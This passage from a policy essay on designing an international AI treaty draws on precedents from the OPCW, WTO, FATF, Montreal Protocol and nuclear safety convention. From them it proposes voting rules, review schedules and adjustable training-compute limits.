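The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used majority voting to get around a Security Council veto. A joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia blocked the renewal of its mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's own investigators could then establish only whether an attack had taken place. In June 2018 Britain and other governments took the question to a special conference of the convention's parties, where decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. The conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the attackers. Russia objected that only the Security Council could grant such a power.

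The new team reported in April 2020 that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could regain these rights only by completing the steps the Council had demanded. It remained a party and still had all its duties.

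President Bashar al-Assad's government rejected the findings and kept resisting until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW in and took its experts to suspected sites during 2025. The votes had preserved an official account of the attacks and a list of unanswered questions for a government willing to address them, but had not secured this access.

### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

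World Trade Organization (WTO) members went further and made it nearly impossible to block a ruling. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could stop the others from adopting the panel's report. Under the present rule, called reverse consensus, members adopt the report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Members never reject a report this way because the winning government would have to agree.

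In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged the tariffs and won, first before the panel and then on appeal in November 2003. The EU was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December. Economic pressure backed the WTO ruling, but it did not back the IAEA's findings on Iran once the Security Council was divided.

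Appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus. The United States argued that the judges had exceeded their powers and began blocking appointments. By December 2019 only one of the seven judges remained, and an appeal needs three. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a dispute with the EU over nickel exports. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

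Budgets can be vulnerable in the same way. *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that vetoes left the OSCE without an approved annual budget from 2021 until March 2026, so it operated on monthly payments at the 2021 level. An AI treaty could guard against both tactics by keeping reviewers in office until the parties replace them and by continuing the last budget automatically.

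### Reviews that start by the calendar

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires its parties to meet at least every three years, so a review can start without a vote. Before each meeting, every party reports on the safety of its civilian nuclear power plants and answers written questions from the others. Groups of countries then discuss each report in private. A bad report carries no penalty, and the meeting's summary requires consensus.

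Scheduled reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety ensured that other governments could ask about a problem with Japan's nuclear regulator, but not that Japan would fix it. The convention requires parties to separate nuclear regulators from bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it. Japan had been through four reviews before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the accident partly on collusion between regulators and the industry. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012.

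The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews countries on a schedule and attaches consequences to poor results. Experts from other countries read a government's laws, visit its officials and banks, and grade its performance. The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls on governments to take protective measures. It updates both lists three times a year.

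Pakistan went on the grey list in June 2018. It belongs to a regional partner of the FATF, not the FATF itself, so it had no veto. It changed its laws, prosecuted more cases of terrorist financing and left the list in October 2022, after inspectors had visited to confirm the changes. Banks often make extra checks on business with listed countries, which gives governments an economic reason to act. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after grey-listing. They used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of listing from that of the weaknesses that led to it, which is difficult.

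The FATF has found it harder to act against a large member. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but over the next two years it did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia.

An AI body could publish a similar list of countries that fail to supervise large training runs, and chip sellers and cloud companies could then check customers in those countries more carefully. As with access to chips, the pressure would fall mainly on countries that import their computing power.

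### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals that it already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the change, called an adjustment, by two-thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

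The protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise, but better scientific evidence and cheaper substitutes also made agreement easier.

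The US Congress prepared for these changes through the Clean Air Act, which requires regulators to speed up the American timetable when the protocol's timetable is sped up. Without such a law, a vote by the parties may have little effect in domestic law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce.

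An adjustment clause would let the parties to an AI treaty lower a training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP without asking every parliament to ratify an amendment. The clause would have to be narrow, for instance by allowing changes to the number but not new bans on research.

### Which rule for which decision?

An AI treaty could use different voting rules for opening a review and for adopting a verdict, because governments that would never accept a verdict against them might still let a review begin.

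| Decision | Suitable rule | What the United States or China would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a review | A fixed date for every party; an extra review after an incident if ten parties ask | A threshold so low that a rival and a few allies could demand constant reviews |
| Finding facts | Independent experts publish a report unless every party rejects it | Experts with free access to training code or military sites |
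| Judging compliance | Two-thirds of the votes cast, without the accused state | Automatic penalties after a lost vote |
| Changing the rules | Adjustment of listed numbers by separate majorities of states with and without frontier developers | A lower limit that binds them against their will |

A low threshold at the first stage has good precedent. Ten states can launch a Moscow Mechanism mission, and only a three-quarters vote can stop a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty with few members would need a lower threshold.

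Establishing facts and judging compliance need separate rules because a government may tolerate one and not the other. In the Syrian case, technical staff identified the air force as responsible a year before governments voted on the consequences. After the Medicare breach, experts could have published a timeline of what OpenAI and American officials knew. The United States might accept this if it could comment on a draft and withhold trade secrets. It could still contest any later vote on whether it had broken the treaty.

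Excluding the accused state from the vote works badly in a very small body. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council with two members, the United States and China. If the accused member could not vote, its rival would judge it alone. In a council of 15, 14 members could still vote, and a two-thirds majority would require at least ten of them if nobody abstained.

Scher and colleagues prefer that rule changes require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the Council can respond quickly. Two vetoes would protect the leading powers, but either veto could still block an urgent change. Finke discusses letting a council of experts approve any relaxation of the limits. States and experts might weigh mass unemployment against the loss of control over AI very differently, so Finke suggests that the council could answer narrower technical questions. A government could more easily accept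 experts' judgment on whether a safety method works than on how much risk its citizens should bear.

The leading powers might also demand a right to opt out of changes they vote against. The whaling convention gives members 90 days to object to a new rule, and Norway still hunts whales commercially because it objected to the 1982 ban. A similar right would make an AI treaty easier to join, but it would weaken any limit on training. If China opted out of a stricter limit, the United States would have little reason to follow it.

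### Is a review every five years frequent enough?

The usual five-year interval between arms control conferences is too long for limits on AI, because measures of AI capability can become outdated much sooner. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 original problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

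The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers. The corrections probably account for some of the increase, but not most of it. Mathematical ability doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. But if a treaty had used this test to decide when governments should meet, the treaty would have needed a new test before its first review conference.

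Limits on computing power would also become outdated if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what originally took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 243 (3⁵) times as much. With yearly votes that take effect after six months, as under the Montreal Protocol, training would become about five times (3^1.5) more efficient before a new limit applied. Past trends may not continue, so the parties would need to measure progress each year rather than write a fixed rate into the treaty.

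Different decisions could follow different timetables. Parties could report serious incidents within days and discuss them at quarterly meetings like those of the IAEA Board. They could adjust training limits once a year and keep the five-year conference for questions that change more slowly, such as the treaty's aims and how to share its costs. Australia learned of the Medicare breach on 10 September 2026. A quarterly body could have discussed it by December, while a five-year conference, if last held in 2025, would not have met again until 2030.

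More frequent reviews would burden small governments with few AI specialists, but countries without large data centres could file a short annual declaration instead. The parties would also need to meet whenever a state announced it was leaving. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements, so even a yearly meeting might come after the state had left.
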